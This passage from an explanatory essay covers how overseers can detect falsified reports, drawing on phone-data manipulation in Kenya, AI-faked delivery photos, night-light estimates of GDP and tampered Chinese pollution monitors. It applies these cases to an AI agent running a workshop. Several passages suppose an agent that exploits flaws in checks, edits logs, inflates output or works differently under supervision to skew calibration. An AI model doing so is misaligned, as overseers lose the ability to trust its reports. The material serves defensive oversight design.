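| Allows for how the weight itself affects faking | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Giving the indicator the weight that was best for honest data is as bad here as ignoring it. Repeatedly re-estimating the weight removes most of the error, but Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always lower than the one where this process settles. Near that point, lowering the weight slightly barely reduces accuracy for a given set of data, and it improves the data because people fake less.

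The best weight, 0.59, is hard to keep to because reporters fake less under it, and a new analysis of the cleaner data would put the best weight at 0.74. If the overseer then raises the weight to 0.74, reporters will start faking more again.

In the model, the best weight can be above 1, the value for honest data, if manipulation is mild and the worst performers are the most inclined to fake. Faking then mainly narrows the visible gap between good and bad performers. The best weight can also be above 1 if the decision-maker values the skill that goes into gaming, as a college might value a talent for studying to the test.

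### Measuring the cost of faking in Kenya

An overseer needs to know how hard each indicator is to move. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, set out to measure this in Kenya, where lenders use applicants' phone records to decide on small loans, which gives borrowers a reason to learn what the lenders look for. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Similarly, an AI agent might take a long time to find a flaw in a check but could then exploit it in thousands of reports almost immediately.

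The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how they used their phones. In some weeks, everyone who uploaded data received the same payment whatever they did. In others, the researchers paid for a single behaviour chosen at random, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. How much people changed a behaviour for a given reward showed how hard it was for them to change.

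Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight revised the estimates in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). In their model, changing a behaviour by *d* actions a week costs a person ½*cd*², so a reward of *β* per action leads them to change it by *β* ÷ *c*. They estimated *c* at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent per action would lead a person to send about 29 extra texts a week but make only about two extra calls.

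Their results also suggest when involving outsiders makes faking harder. Receiving a call had a *c* of 1.11, more than twice that of making one. Receiving a text had almost the same *c* as sending one (0.037 and 0.035), presumably because a friend will send texts on request. The number of *different people* who texted a participant was much harder to change, with a *c* of 6.04. These figures are not strictly comparable, since people have fewer correspondents than texts to begin with, but they suggest that an overseer should count separate counterparties rather than the records they supply.

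In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers had already established their incomes, and making more calls does not raise a person's income, so any change in behaviour was faking. Some participants saw only the prize, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction among participants who did not know the formula, compared with 75.4% among those who did.

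Björkegren and colleagues compared a standard formula, fitted to honest behaviour, with one that allowed for how hard the behaviour was to fake. Across all the prizes, the standard formula's typical error was $3.78 when participants did not know the formula and $4.64 when they did, an increase of 23%. When participants knew the adjusted formula, its error was $4.13, which is 9.3% above $3.78. The adjusted formula was slightly worse on honest data, and its advantage for the income prize alone was too small to distinguish from chance. Phone use was a poor guide to income in the first place, explaining under 3% of the variation.

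The researchers also tested leaving out the behaviours that were easiest to fake. In simulations, this did worse than giving them less weight, because even behaviours that are easy to fake carry some information.

An overseer who guesses how hard each indicator is to fake may guess badly. The team asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how far Kenyans would shift each behaviour. The difficulty implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Measuring may be easier with an AI agent than it was with people in Nairobi. A developer could put the agent in a test environment, reward it for moving one indicator at a time, and record how far it moves each one and how. The developer would have to repeat this for each new model, since an indicator that one model can't fake may be easy for the next.

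### Photographs as proof of delivery or damage

Better tools can also make an indicator easier to fake. Delivery companies ask drivers to photograph an order at the customer's door. Drivers could always take the photo and then leave with the food, but they used to have to go to the door first. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of it on the customer's porch.

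The customer, the writer Byrne Hobart, posted the picture next to a photograph of the real door. According to The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas*, the fake roughly matched the door's leaded glass, the tiled porch and the doormat. Drivers can see photographs from earlier deliveries to an address, which may explain the resemblance. According to SlashGear's *DoorDash Bans Driver Using AI Images To Fake Deliveries*, online discussion of the post suggested that the same driver had often done this in the area. Hobart admitted that such a story would be easy to invent, but DoorDash investigated and banned the driver.

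People had reasons to fake deliveries before image generators made it easy. The Associated Press's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring to make DoorDash pay for deliveries that never occurred. With an image generator, a single driver can now produce a plausible picture of a particular porch in moments.

The same thing has happened to photographs of damaged goods. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, reports on online shoppers who use generated pictures to claim refunds without returning anything. A court in Hunan province convicted a man who made pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, collected more than 100 refunds and resold the undamaged fruit. The goods were worth just over 16,000 yuan in total, an average of at most about 160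 yuan per refund. With amounts that small, the fraud is only worthwhile if each fake costs very little to make.

In another case, a clothing seller agreed to refund a buyer who would cut up the garment and send a photograph. This check was sensible when producing the photograph required actually cutting the garment, because the buyer could not keep it and also get the money. The buyer sent a picture with suspiciously neat, saw-toothed cuts, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. When the seller pointed this out, the buyer dropped the claim but filed it again the next day, and the platform paid.

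A lawyer whom 肖 interviewed explained that it is easy to submit a generated picture but hard for a seller to prove that it was generated, partly because platforms compress uploaded images and can strip out the original file data. Hobart was better placed because he could look at his own porch, while the clothing seller could see the garment only in the buyer's pictures.

An overseer should record when they judged an indicator hard to fake and what assumptions they made. If they trusted a picture because they assumed nobody could produce it without going to the place it shows, they should review that judgement whenever image generators improve.

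### Ranking the evidence an agent might offer or leave

The table ranks eight kinds of evidence for the claim that the workshop made 10,000 parts, from easiest to hardest to fake. The ranking applies when the overseer gets outside records directly from whoever holds them, because a picture of a bank balance forwarded by the agent counts only as a screenshot.

| Evidence | What a false version would take | Reason for its place |
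|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | One sentence | A false statement costs no more than a true one |
| A screenshot | A generated image, or a real screenshot of a page the agent built | The picture only has to look right once |
| A log the agent can edit | False entries with matching times and totals | This takes more care than a screenshot, but no outsider has to help |
| A bank balance on one day | A short loan | The money is real, but the balance does not show who paid it or why |
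| A sealed electricity meter | About $120 of wasted electricity, or a broken seal | The seal protects the reading but cannot prevent waste |
| Satellite data | Lorries, lights or heat that make the site look busy | The agent cannot reach the instrument, but images show only the outside of the building |
| A counterparty's record | Independent customers or couriers willing to lie | Outsiders risk their own money or reputation |
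| An unannounced visit | Enough convincing stock on site at all times | The inspector chooses what to count, weigh and cut open |

The bank balance ranks low because someone can move money in before a check and out afterward. Borrowing $2,000 overnight at 10% a year costs about 55 cents. A list of payments from known customers would be much better evidence and would belong with the counterparty's records.

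The order in the lower half depends on the claim. Satellite data are weak evidence that an agent made small plastic parts, but they could be harder to fake than a contractor's invoice if the agent claimed to have built a warehouse. If the agent can log in to a customer's system and confirm deliveries, the customer's record is no better than a log the agent can edit. Even an unannounced visit offers little protection if the inspector samples only the top of the tank.

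## Calibrating an indicator on reports known to be honest

The workshop's overseer estimates how many parts were made from the electricity used, assuming that the idle building uses 500 kWh a week and each part takes another 0.2 kWh. To replace these assumptions with measurements, someone has to record the electricity use in weeks when the overseer knows the true output.

In a workshop, a person can stand by the machines and count, but nobody can count everything a country produces. Economists who compare growth figures with night lights have therefore had to calibrate without being sure which governments report honestly.

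### Growth seen from space

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything it produces in a year, and its own government usually calculates it. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012), the economists Vernon Henderson, Adam Storeygard and David Weil compared the GDP of 188 countries with the light those countries gave off between 1992 and 2008. They reasoned that people use more light as they grow richer, because nearly everything people consume in the evening requires it. American military weather satellites measured the light. Each patch of just under a square kilometre had a yearly brightness score from 0 (dark) to 63 (the most the sensor could record), and the economists averaged these scores over each country.

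They then estimated

ln(GDP) = country term + year term + 0.277 × ln(lights),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The country term absorbs lasting differences between countries. The year term absorbs whatever affected all of them at once, such as a worldwide boom or a new satellite. The number 0.277 therefore shows how far countries whose lights grew unusually fast also reported unusually fast growth. It is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If one country's lights brighten by 10% while lights elsewhere stay the same, its reported GDP tends to rise about 2.7% more than GDP elsewhere.

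The GDP figures behind that number came from honest and dishonest governments alike, so an overseer who used 0.277 as a standard for honesty would build some of the exaggeration into the standard. Comparing one country with the average also can't distinguish exaggeration from real growth that emits little light. Myanmar's reported GDP had grown much faster than its lights, and Henderson and colleagues suggested that its government might be exaggerating, but real growth of that kind would produce the same gap.

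### How the slope reveals exaggeration

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) studies exaggeration in official GDP figures without first assuming how much light an economy of a given size should emit. It compares the elasticity of reported GDP with respect to night-time light in democracies, where opponents and journalists can challenge official figures, with the same elasticity in autocracies, where they mostly cannot.

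Let *y* be the true growth of an economy in one year. An honest statistical office estimates it with some error:

honest figure = *βy* + error.

Lights also grow with the economy, at their own rate and with their own error:

growth in lights = *γy* + error.

Since 1% more light points to 1 ÷ *γ* per cent of true growth, leaving the errors aside gives

honest figure = (*β* ÷ *γ*) × growth in lights.

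Now suppose an autocratic government multiplies the honest figure by 1 + *σ* before publishing it. If *σ* is 0.2, it reports 1.2% when the honest figure is 1%, and 12% when the honest figure is 10%. Martinez let the exaggeration rise with a country's score *a* on a scale of autocracy, so that

reported growth = (1 + *σa*) × (*β* ÷ *γ*) × growth in lights.

Multiplying out the bracket splits this into two terms:

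reported growth = (*β* ÷ *γ*) × growth in lights + *σ*(*β* ÷ *γ*) × (*a* × growth in lights).

The last term contains an *interaction*, lights multiplied by autocracy. If autocracies don't exaggerate in this way, *σ* is zero and the interaction disappears. If they do, an extra unit of light goes with more reported growth in more autocratic countries. Dividing the interaction's coefficient by the coefficient on lights alone gives *σ*, because *β* ÷ *γ* cancels.

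Magee and Doces ran a simpler test in 2015, checking roughly whether autocracies report more growth than their lights suggest. But autocracies may have different industries or policies on electricity supply, which could produce a constant gap between growth and lights without any lying. Martinez's equation puts constant gaps into separate terms for autocracy itself. It therefore misses a government that adds a flat one percentage point to growth every year, because that exaggeration is also a constant gap.

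The April 2018 version of the paper applies the method to 179 countries from 1992 to 2008. Its measure of autocracy is an index from the American organisation Freedom House, rescaled to run from 0 for the freest countries to 6 for the least free. The coefficient on lights alone was 0.238 and the coefficient on the interaction was 0.012, so

*σ* = 0.012 ÷ 0.238 ≈ 0.05.

Each point on the index thus goes with about 5% more exaggeration, and the least free countries inflate their growth by a factor of about 1 + (6 × 0.05) = 1.3. The elasticity of reported GDP with respect to lights is 0.24 in the freest countries and 0.31 in the least free. If lights brightened by 10%, the freest countries would report about 2.3% more GDP and the least free about 3.0%.

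When Martinez estimated a separate elasticity for each value of the index, instead of fitting a straight line over the whole scale, it jumped at the most autocratic end, where the implied factor was 1.39. In a stricter test, he gave every country its own elasticity and used only changes in regime within countries. The factor fell to 1.22, and the evidence for it was weaker (*p* = 0.085), partly because few countries move far along the scale in 17 years.

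The published version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022), estimates that autocracies overstate GDP growth by about 35%, so a true growth rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%. The estimate uses data from 184 countries up to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

The 35% is how much more autocracies inflate their growth than democracies do, and nobody has shown that democracies are perfectly honest. If democracies inflated their growth by 5%, autocracies would be inflating theirs by about 42% (1.35 × 1.05 ≈ 1.42). Calibrating against the reporters with the least opportunity to lie can therefore show how much more the others exaggerate, but it can't detect exaggeration common to both groups.

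### Where the gap grows and where it vanishes

A steeper slope in autocracies could have causes other than lying. Fisman and Wei had handled a similar problem in customs records by checking whether the gap grew where importers had more to gain, and Martinez applied the same check to governments.

The difference between autocracies and democracies was larger in years when lights grew slowly, which is when a government most needs better news, and in the year before an election. Foreign aid provided a sharper test. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to poor countries, offers grants and cheap loans only to countries below an income threshold, which gives their governments a reason not to look too rich. Among countries that began below the threshold, autocracies showed the steeper slope only after they passed it and lost eligibility.

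Martinez also split GDP into its components. The steeper slope appeared in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on the government's own information. It did not appear in private consumption, which can be partly checked against household surveys, or in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. It was also absent in countries that subscribe to the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing data, although that may be because honest governments are more willing to subscribe.

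Correcting for the exaggeration changes which countries look successful. The 20 fastest-growing countries between 1992 and 2008 included only four that were free by Freedom House's definition according to official figures, but nine after Martinez's correction. Myanmar's economy more than tripled according to official figures, but grew to a little under two and a half times its starting size according to the corrected ones.

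### What else changes the light

Night-time lights are a much poorer guide to a country's growth than early users believed. In *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) recalculated how much of the variation in GDP within countries the lights explained in Henderson, Storeygard and Weil's data. The original figure was 77%, but the software had wrongly included variation explained by the year terms, such as good and bad years for the whole world. The correct figure was 21%.

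Part of the reason is what the satellites can detect. Gibson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers lit up dark wilderness to test the older satellites. They needed a bank of 1,000-watt lamps with reflectors pointing at the sky, and even then the satellites registered the light on only half the nights. The newer instrument, VIIRS, in use since 2012, is more accurate but passes overhead at about 1.30 in the morning, so it will detect a new suburb whose street lamps burn all night but miss a restaurant that adds outdoor tables and stays open until nine.

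Gibson and colleagues found this pattern in 3,109 American counties between 2012 and 2019. A 1% increase in the lit area was associated with 0.27% more GDP, compared with only 0.03% more for a 1% increase in the average brightness of that area. Areas rarely go dark again once lit, so a recession may not show up as clearly as a boom.

The elasticity also depends on where and how economists measure it. In studies of the United States and China, it was close to 1 when they compared richer places with poorer ones, but usually below 0.1 when they followed the same places over time. Combining small areas into larger ones raised the elasticity in China and Indonesia but lowered it in the United States, where lights have been dimming while the economy grows.

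These differences matter because researchers often borrow an elasticity from elsewhere. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2020) estimated that India's sudden withdrawal of banknotes in 2016 had reduced the growth of district lights by 12 percentage points. They multiplied this by 0.3, the rounded figure from Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, and concluded that output had fallen by 3.6 points. But the 0.3 was estimated from data on whole countries, taken by older satellites in an earlier period. If the right elasticity for Indian districts were anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the loss could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.2 points.

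Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, worked out why the scale of the map matters. Suppose that in the smallest locations, output has an elasticity *μ* with respect to light. The elasticity that a researcher will find in larger units, such as provinces, is approximately

*μ*(1 − *κ*) + (1 − *μ*)(*δ* − ½*μρ*).

Here *κ* is the share of the variation in lights that is noise, meaning changes unrelated to output. Noise pulls the estimate towards zero. The second part comes from adding small locations together. In this part, *δ* measures how strongly a unit's total light rises with its size, and *ρ* measures how strongly that total is associated with unevenness inside the unit.

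If *μ* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.2, the estimate in the smallest locations is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because there is nothing to add together. In provinces with *δ* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0, the estimate is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7, although nothing about the economy has changed. The second term disappears only if *μ* is exactly 1.

Fiaschi and colleagues found elasticities close to 1 at the finest scale in Italy and the United States, and roughly so in Brazil. They were well below 1 in Indonesia and Kenya, though in Indonesia they rose towards 1 when the researchers combined districts into provinces. A rule that worked in the richer countries would therefore mislead in a poorer, more agricultural or dimly lit one unless someone recalibrated it there.

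### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

To turn a change in lights into a change in GDP, an economist needs the right elasticity for that place, period, scale and satellite. Every problem above can make this conversion wrong. Martinez needs less, because he divides one elasticity by another, and an error that scales both equally cancels out. Suppose noise in the lights halved every measured elasticity, from a true value of 0.48 to 0.24 in the freest countries and from 0.62 to 0.31 in the least free. The ratio would still be about 1.3.

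Several other objections are also much weaker here. Martinez uses national totals, and the same satellites observe democracies and autocracies in any given year. The poor fit makes his estimates less precise, but random scatter alone does not make the slope steeper for one kind of government.

Known faults in the older satellites also matter less at this scale. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating the Global South*, corrected the older data for light that spills into neighbouring patches and for the brightness cap of 63, which makes all very bright places look alike. The corrections helped most in comparisons of small areas and made little difference for large ones.

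Martinez's result could be wrong if something other than lying makes the slope steeper in autocracies than in democracies. The dimming of American lights is an example. If rich countries grow while using less light, and most rich countries are democracies, their elasticity will be low for reasons unrelated to honesty. Martinez tested for differences in initial income, level of development, urbanisation, access to electricity and the concentration of activity in a few places, and none of them explained the result.

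Noise is harder to rule out as an explanation if it differs between the two groups. Growth might swing more widely in autocracies, so that a larger share of the changes in their lights reflects real changes in the economy. If noise reduced the slope by 50% in democracies but by only 35% in autocracies, the ratio would be 0.65 ÷ 0.5 = 1.3 even if every reported figure were true. But this would steepen the slope for every component of GDP, since the lights are the same for all of them, so it can't easily explain why the effect appears in government spending and investment but not in consumption or trade.

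The breakdown by component is therefore the strongest support for Martinez's interpretation, but it doesn't rule out that autocracies really do spend more on roads and palaces for each unit of extra light. Martinez found that changes in the make-up of GDP did not account for the steeper slope, which makes this less likely. His estimate is an average over many countries and years, so it cannot show that any particular country exaggerated its figures.

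### Did Russia's economy shrink?

In *Opinion piece on Russia in The New York Times* (May 2026), Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, challenged Russia's claim that its economy grew by about 13% between 2020 and 2024. She wrote that Sweden had measured Russia's night lights and estimated that the economy had instead shrunk by about 8%.

Malmer Stenergard did not name a study or give the satellite, area or elasticity behind the estimate. *Russia's economy is much worse than it seems* (Ma, 2026), Fortune's report on her article, does not give them either. The missing elasticity matters because it largely determines the implied change in GDP. With an elasticity of 1, lights that dimmed by 8% would imply an 8% fall in GDP. With Henderson, Storeygard and Weil's 0.277, they would imply a fall of only about 2%, and lights would have to dim by 26% to imply an 8% fall.

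An analyst could find support for either number in the same 2012 paper. A brief on Ukraine's Donbas region, in the series FREE Policy Briefs, converted lights into output one for one and quoted the paper's statement that the elasticity of lights with respect to income is close to one. That elasticity describes how much light changes when income does, but an analyst who has only the lights needs the 0.277, which describes how much reported GDP changes when light does. The two differ because much of the change in lights is noise, so a cautious estimate of GDP should change less than the lights do.

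The 0.277 also applies to growth relative to other countries in the same year. A country whose lights have not changed may still be growing at the rate the year term implies, just as the United States has grown while its lights have dimmed.

Hande, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding light on the Russia-Ukraine War*, found virtually no change in Russia's total night-time light between 2022 and 2025, while Ukraine's fell by half. Their summary, *The economies of Russia and Ukraine in the war* (2025), puts Russia's low point in 2023, with some recovery afterwards. They compared one January with the next, and their period only partly overlaps with Sweden's, so both results could be right. But if total light barely changed, a claim that the economy contracted deeply in those years needs other evidence. *Russia's Wartime Economy*, by Barbakadze, Fidrmuc and colleagues, also used night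 lights and reported an overall slowdown after the invasion, strongest in the west and north-west, though a slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the economy shrank.

War changes the relation between light and output, which makes any elasticity estimated in peacetime less reliable. Hande and colleagues found that regions at the front were surprisingly bright and suggested that the armies' supply operations were the cause. They also had to correct for clouds, gas flares and the northern lights. The Russian city of Belgorod, near the Ukrainian border, looked brighter in 2022 than in 2021, and the Payne Institute's *Mapping of Dimmed Nighttime Lights in Ukraine During the War* suggests that more snow on the ground may be the reason.

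Other changes could make Russia look poorer than it is. Gibson and colleagues list the switch from halogen lamps to LEDs among the reasons why old elasticities stop working. Towns under drone attack may lose power or switch off their lamps while their factories keep working by day. An arms factory that adds a night shift indoors can raise GDP a lot while adding very little visible light. The last possibility matters because analysts at the Bank of Finland found that nearly all Russia's growth since 2022 had come from industries connected with the war, according to BlackSeaNews' *«Гражданская экономика России встала»*, an October 2026 article relaying a report in The Moscow Times. This is consistent with Hande and colleagues' reading of the flat lights as a sign that civilian activity had declined while military production grew.

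None of these problems makes the 13% figure credible. The Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics' *Financing the Russian War Economy* (2025) argues that Russia understates inflation, which would make its reported growth too high. Officially, growth in 2024 was 4.1% and inflation was 9.5%. But the central bank's interest rate was 21%, and if interest rates stood as far above inflation as they did before the war, inflation was closer to 20%. With prices rising that fast, the same spending in roubles would mean output fell by about 5% in 2024 alone. This is a rough estimate, because consumer prices differ from the prices of tanks and exported oil. The institute concluded that modest real growth was still possible, given how much the government was spending on the war.

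Martinez's estimate does not support the Swedish figure either. If Russia inflated its growth by the average 35%, true growth over the period would be 13 ÷ 1.35, or just under 10%. Inflating growth by a percentage cannot turn a contraction into an expansion, so Sweden's claim requires a different and much larger kind of falsification. The public evidence makes it reasonable to doubt the reported 13% growth, but it does not establish an 8% fall.

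Sweden's finance minister, Elisabeth Svantesson, made an even rougher use of lights at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She pointed out that Moscow looked dimmer in a satellite picture from 2023 than in one from 2021, according to Spotmedia's *How well Moscow is doing is visible at night. From satellite*. Nobody can tell what that dimming means without knowing how much two pictures of Moscow normally differ when the economy has not changed.

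### Twelve supervised weeks in the workshop

The workshop's overseer can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring true output directly for a while. Suppose they pay someone to spend twelve weeks in the building, count every good part and read the meter. Output varies between 4,000 and 12,000 parts a week, which helps, because twelve weeks at the same output could not separate the electricity that the building uses from the electricity that the parts use. The line that best fits the twelve weeks is

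kWh = 500 + 0.2 × parts,

and the readings typically miss it by 100 kWh, perhaps because of cold mornings and machines that needed restarting.

In a later week without supervision, the meter shows 2,100 kWh, which the line converts to an estimate of 8,000 parts. An error of 100 kWh corresponds to 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 parts, so the margin of error is 500 parts either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, true output will be within 500 parts of the estimate in about two weeks out of three, and within a little over 1,000 in 19 weeks out of 20.

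If the agent reports 10,000 parts, the line predicts 2,500 kWh, and the reading is 400 kWh short, which is four times the typical error. If it reports 8,600, the reading is only 120 kWh short, which will happen often in weeks with honest reports. The probability that a report is false also depends on how common false reports are, but the calibration shows which gaps are unusual for honest reports.

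The weekly scatter hides a small exaggeration in any one report, but repeating it makes it detectable. Suppose the agent adds 500 parts to every report for 25 weeks. Averaging over 25 independent weeks cuts the typical error from 500 parts to 100. But the line was fitted to only twelve weeks, so near average output its position is uncertain by 100 ÷ √12 ≈ 29 kWh, or about 144 parts. The two errors combine to about 175 parts, so a steady exaggeration of 500 is nearly three times the typical error. Reducing the 144-part error would require better calibration, not more unsupervised weeks.

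The line also goes out of date. If the supervised weeks were in winter and the idle building uses only 400 kWh in summer, then 2,100 kWh in July means 8,500 parts, and an overseer using the winter line would wrongly suspect an honest report of that number. New machines would also make the line outdated. The overseer should also distrust the line for outputs far beyond 12,000, where nobody has checked it.

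Calibration fails more seriously if the agent works differently when someone is watching. Suppose it groups similar orders during the twelve weeks, so the machines rarely cool down and each part takes only 0.16 kWh. The overseer fits the line 500 + 0.16 × parts. After the supervisor leaves, the agent goes back to using 0.2 kWh a part. It makes 8,000 parts, uses 2,100 kWh and reports 10,000 parts. The overseer calculates (2,100 − 500) ÷ 0.16 = 10,000, which matches the false report exactly.

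The agent may cause this without planning to, by working more carefully under supervision, as people often do. Extending the supervision would not help, because the overseer would only get a more precise estimate of a line that does not fit the agent's unsupervised work.

The overseer can protect the calibration by including weeks that the agent could not have recognised in advance. They might pick a week at random after it has ended, when the agent can no longer change how much electricity it used, and have someone count the stock and the shipments. If the count is 8,000 parts, the false line predicts 500 + (0.16 × 8,000) = 1,780 kWh. The meter reads 2,100 kWh, so this one week reveals a gap of more than three typical errors. The check works only if the stock has not been mixed with parts from other weeks and the agent cannot interfere with the count.

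A firm that runs hundreds of similar workshops could use Martinez's method to avoid counting parts in all of them. It could tell half its agents that their continued use depends on the output they report, and tell the other half that it does not. Suppose that for each extra kWh used, the agents with nothing at stake report five more parts and the others report six. This would suggest that the agents with something at stake exaggerate by 20%.

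The firm can assign the incentive at random, which Martinez could not do with autocracy. With enough workshops, differences in machinery or climate should then average out between the groups. The firm would still have to count parts at some sites, because agents with more at stake might actually be more efficient, making six parts with the electricity that others use to make five.

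## Keeping the measuring instrument out of the reporter's control

Suppose the workshop's overseer installs a scale in the loading bay. It weighs every carton and sends the result to the overseer's computer. If the agent ships only 6,000 parts but reports 10,000, the scale should show 300 kg of plastic instead of 500 kg. Someone who wanted it to show 500 kg could interfere in five places:

- *The surroundings of the sensor.* A worker leans on the platform while a carton is on it.
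- *The sensor.* Someone changes the scale's settings so that 3 kg reads as 5 kg.
- *The transmission.* A program adds cartons to the data on the way to the overseer.
- *The stored record.* Someone edits the log afterwards.
- *The rule for excusing missing data.* Someone switches the scale off for half the week and reports a fault. If the overseer fills the gap with the usual output, nobody has to falsify a single number.

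Protecting one of these places can simply move the tampering to another. This happened with China's air pollution monitors.

### Too many days just below the limit

In the 2000s, Chinese cities measured their own air and reported the results to the central government every day. A city's environmental grade depended partly on its share of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below 100. Under the rules for 2006 to 2010, a share above 85% could earn a city 20 points and a share below 30% earned none. In between, the score was

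20 × (share − 30%) ÷ 55%.

Each additional blue-sky day in a year was worth about 0.1 points, and a day with an index of 99 counted as much as one with an index of 40.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of manipulation in the confidential measurements behind the index, which covered 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. Most of the bad days were due to PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. If a city shaved a little off its PM10 readings whenever it narrowly missed the limit, its records would contain too many days just below the limit and too few just above. Ghanem and Zhang estimated how common each kind of day was and calculated

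*θ* = ln(frequency just above) − ln(frequency just below).

Without manipulation, *θ* should be close to zero. If a city recorded 20 days just above the limit and 40 just below, *θ* would be ln 20 − ln 40 = −0.69.

A city can honestly keep pollution below the limit on many days by closing factories or restricting traffic. But pollution also depends on the weather, so no city can control it precisely enough to finish a day at 99 rather than 101. Honest measures therefore should not produce a sudden break in the distribution of daily readings exactly at the limit.

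The test flagged 61 of 111 cities in the 2013 draft of the paper, and about half in the published version. By chance alone, it would have flagged five or six. When Ghanem and Zhang repeated the test at PM10 levels that carried no reward, they found no real sign of a break. They also found fewer suspicious cities in the sulphur dioxide data, a pollutant that rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. But the test cannot detect a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a break.

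A second test compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rain. The weather data came from stations whose staff gained nothing from a better pollution score. In nine pairs, the two cities reported different pollution under at least some conditions, mostly on clear days with little wind. On a clear day, residents can't tell by looking outside that a good score is false, and the true reading is more likely to be near the limit, where a small reduction is enough to meet it. The comparison assumes that neighbouring cities with the same weather have equally dirty air, which may not always hold, and it doesn't identify which city in a pair cheated.

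Cities could also improve their figures without falsifying any readings. A daily average required at least 18 hours of data for gases but only 12 for PM10. Suppose the limit is 150 micrograms per cubic metre, and PM10 averages 120 for half the day and 200 for the other half. The true average is 160. The city could leave out the bad half, blame faulty equipment for the gap, and report 120 as a blue-sky day.

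### Sending the readings straight to the central government

China then automated its monitoring network, with the first group of cities due to finish by January 2013. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, but their readings now went to the central government in real time. The new system also raised an alert when nearby stations disagreed, and a daily PM10 average now required 20 hours of data. In the example above, the city could discard only four of its bad hours, which would leave an average of

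(12 × 120 + 8 × 200) ÷ 20 = 152,

still above the limit.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the switch. Recorded PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35% of the average recorded afterwards, and it stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze and the monitors at US consulates in five cities showed no jump. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier figures must have been too low. Greenstone and colleagues also checked that the stricter requirement for hours of data could not have produced the jump on its own.

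Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have chosen a clean season to hide the jump. But in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. The jump varied widely between cities. Of 74 cities that the researchers could study individually, 33 showed a statistically significant rise, and the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms in 12.

Underreporting was worse in poorer cities, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger evidence of a break in richer ones. Both results could be right, because a break at the limit reveals small adjustments on days that nearly qualified, while the jump at automation reveals the total amount of underreporting. An overseer who relied on only one of these signs would have missed some of the cities identified by the other.

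### Cotton in the samplers

Automation protected the data after they left the instrument, but officials could still reach the instrument itself. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) describes how four government employees in Xi'an tampered with monitoring equipment 28 times in February and early March 2016. The head of one district's monitoring unit put cotton padding into the samplers and had subordinates do the same. He testified that his superior had told him to do whatever it took to bring the readings down.

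In another district of Xi'an, the official in charge of the monitoring stations carried two samplers out of view of the security cameras and stuffed them with 3 cm cotton balls. Two days later, that station recorded about 15 micrograms of fine particles (PM2.5) per cubic metre, while others in the district recorded more than four times as much. Ministry officials in Beijing noticed the abnormal readings, and a court later sentenced seven people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

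The comparison with nearby stations worked because the officials had not tampered with some of them. If they had put the same amount of cotton into every sampler in the district, the readings would have agreed with one another.

According to IFLScience's *Chinese Environmental Officials Arrested for Faking Air Pollution Results*, one official made extra keys and kept computer passwords while a station was moving to a new site. Inspectors later found that someone had wiped the surveillance video for March. Jane Li, in *Chinese officials questioned after cotton wool shoved in equipment*, relays a newspaper report that one official was also accused of changing pollution data stored on a computer.

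Someone can lower a pollution reading without touching the equipment by cleaning only the air around it. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of a monitor, though they suspect this is less common than misreporting. *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li, 2018) reports that a water truck driver lost his job over one such episode. Sealing the instrument can't prevent this, because a sampler has to take in the air around it.

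The prison sentences in Xi'an did not end the tampering. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018) reports that in May 2018 a court convicted the former head of environmental protection in the city of Linfen and others of tampering with monitors and falsifying data.

### Checking power plants from space

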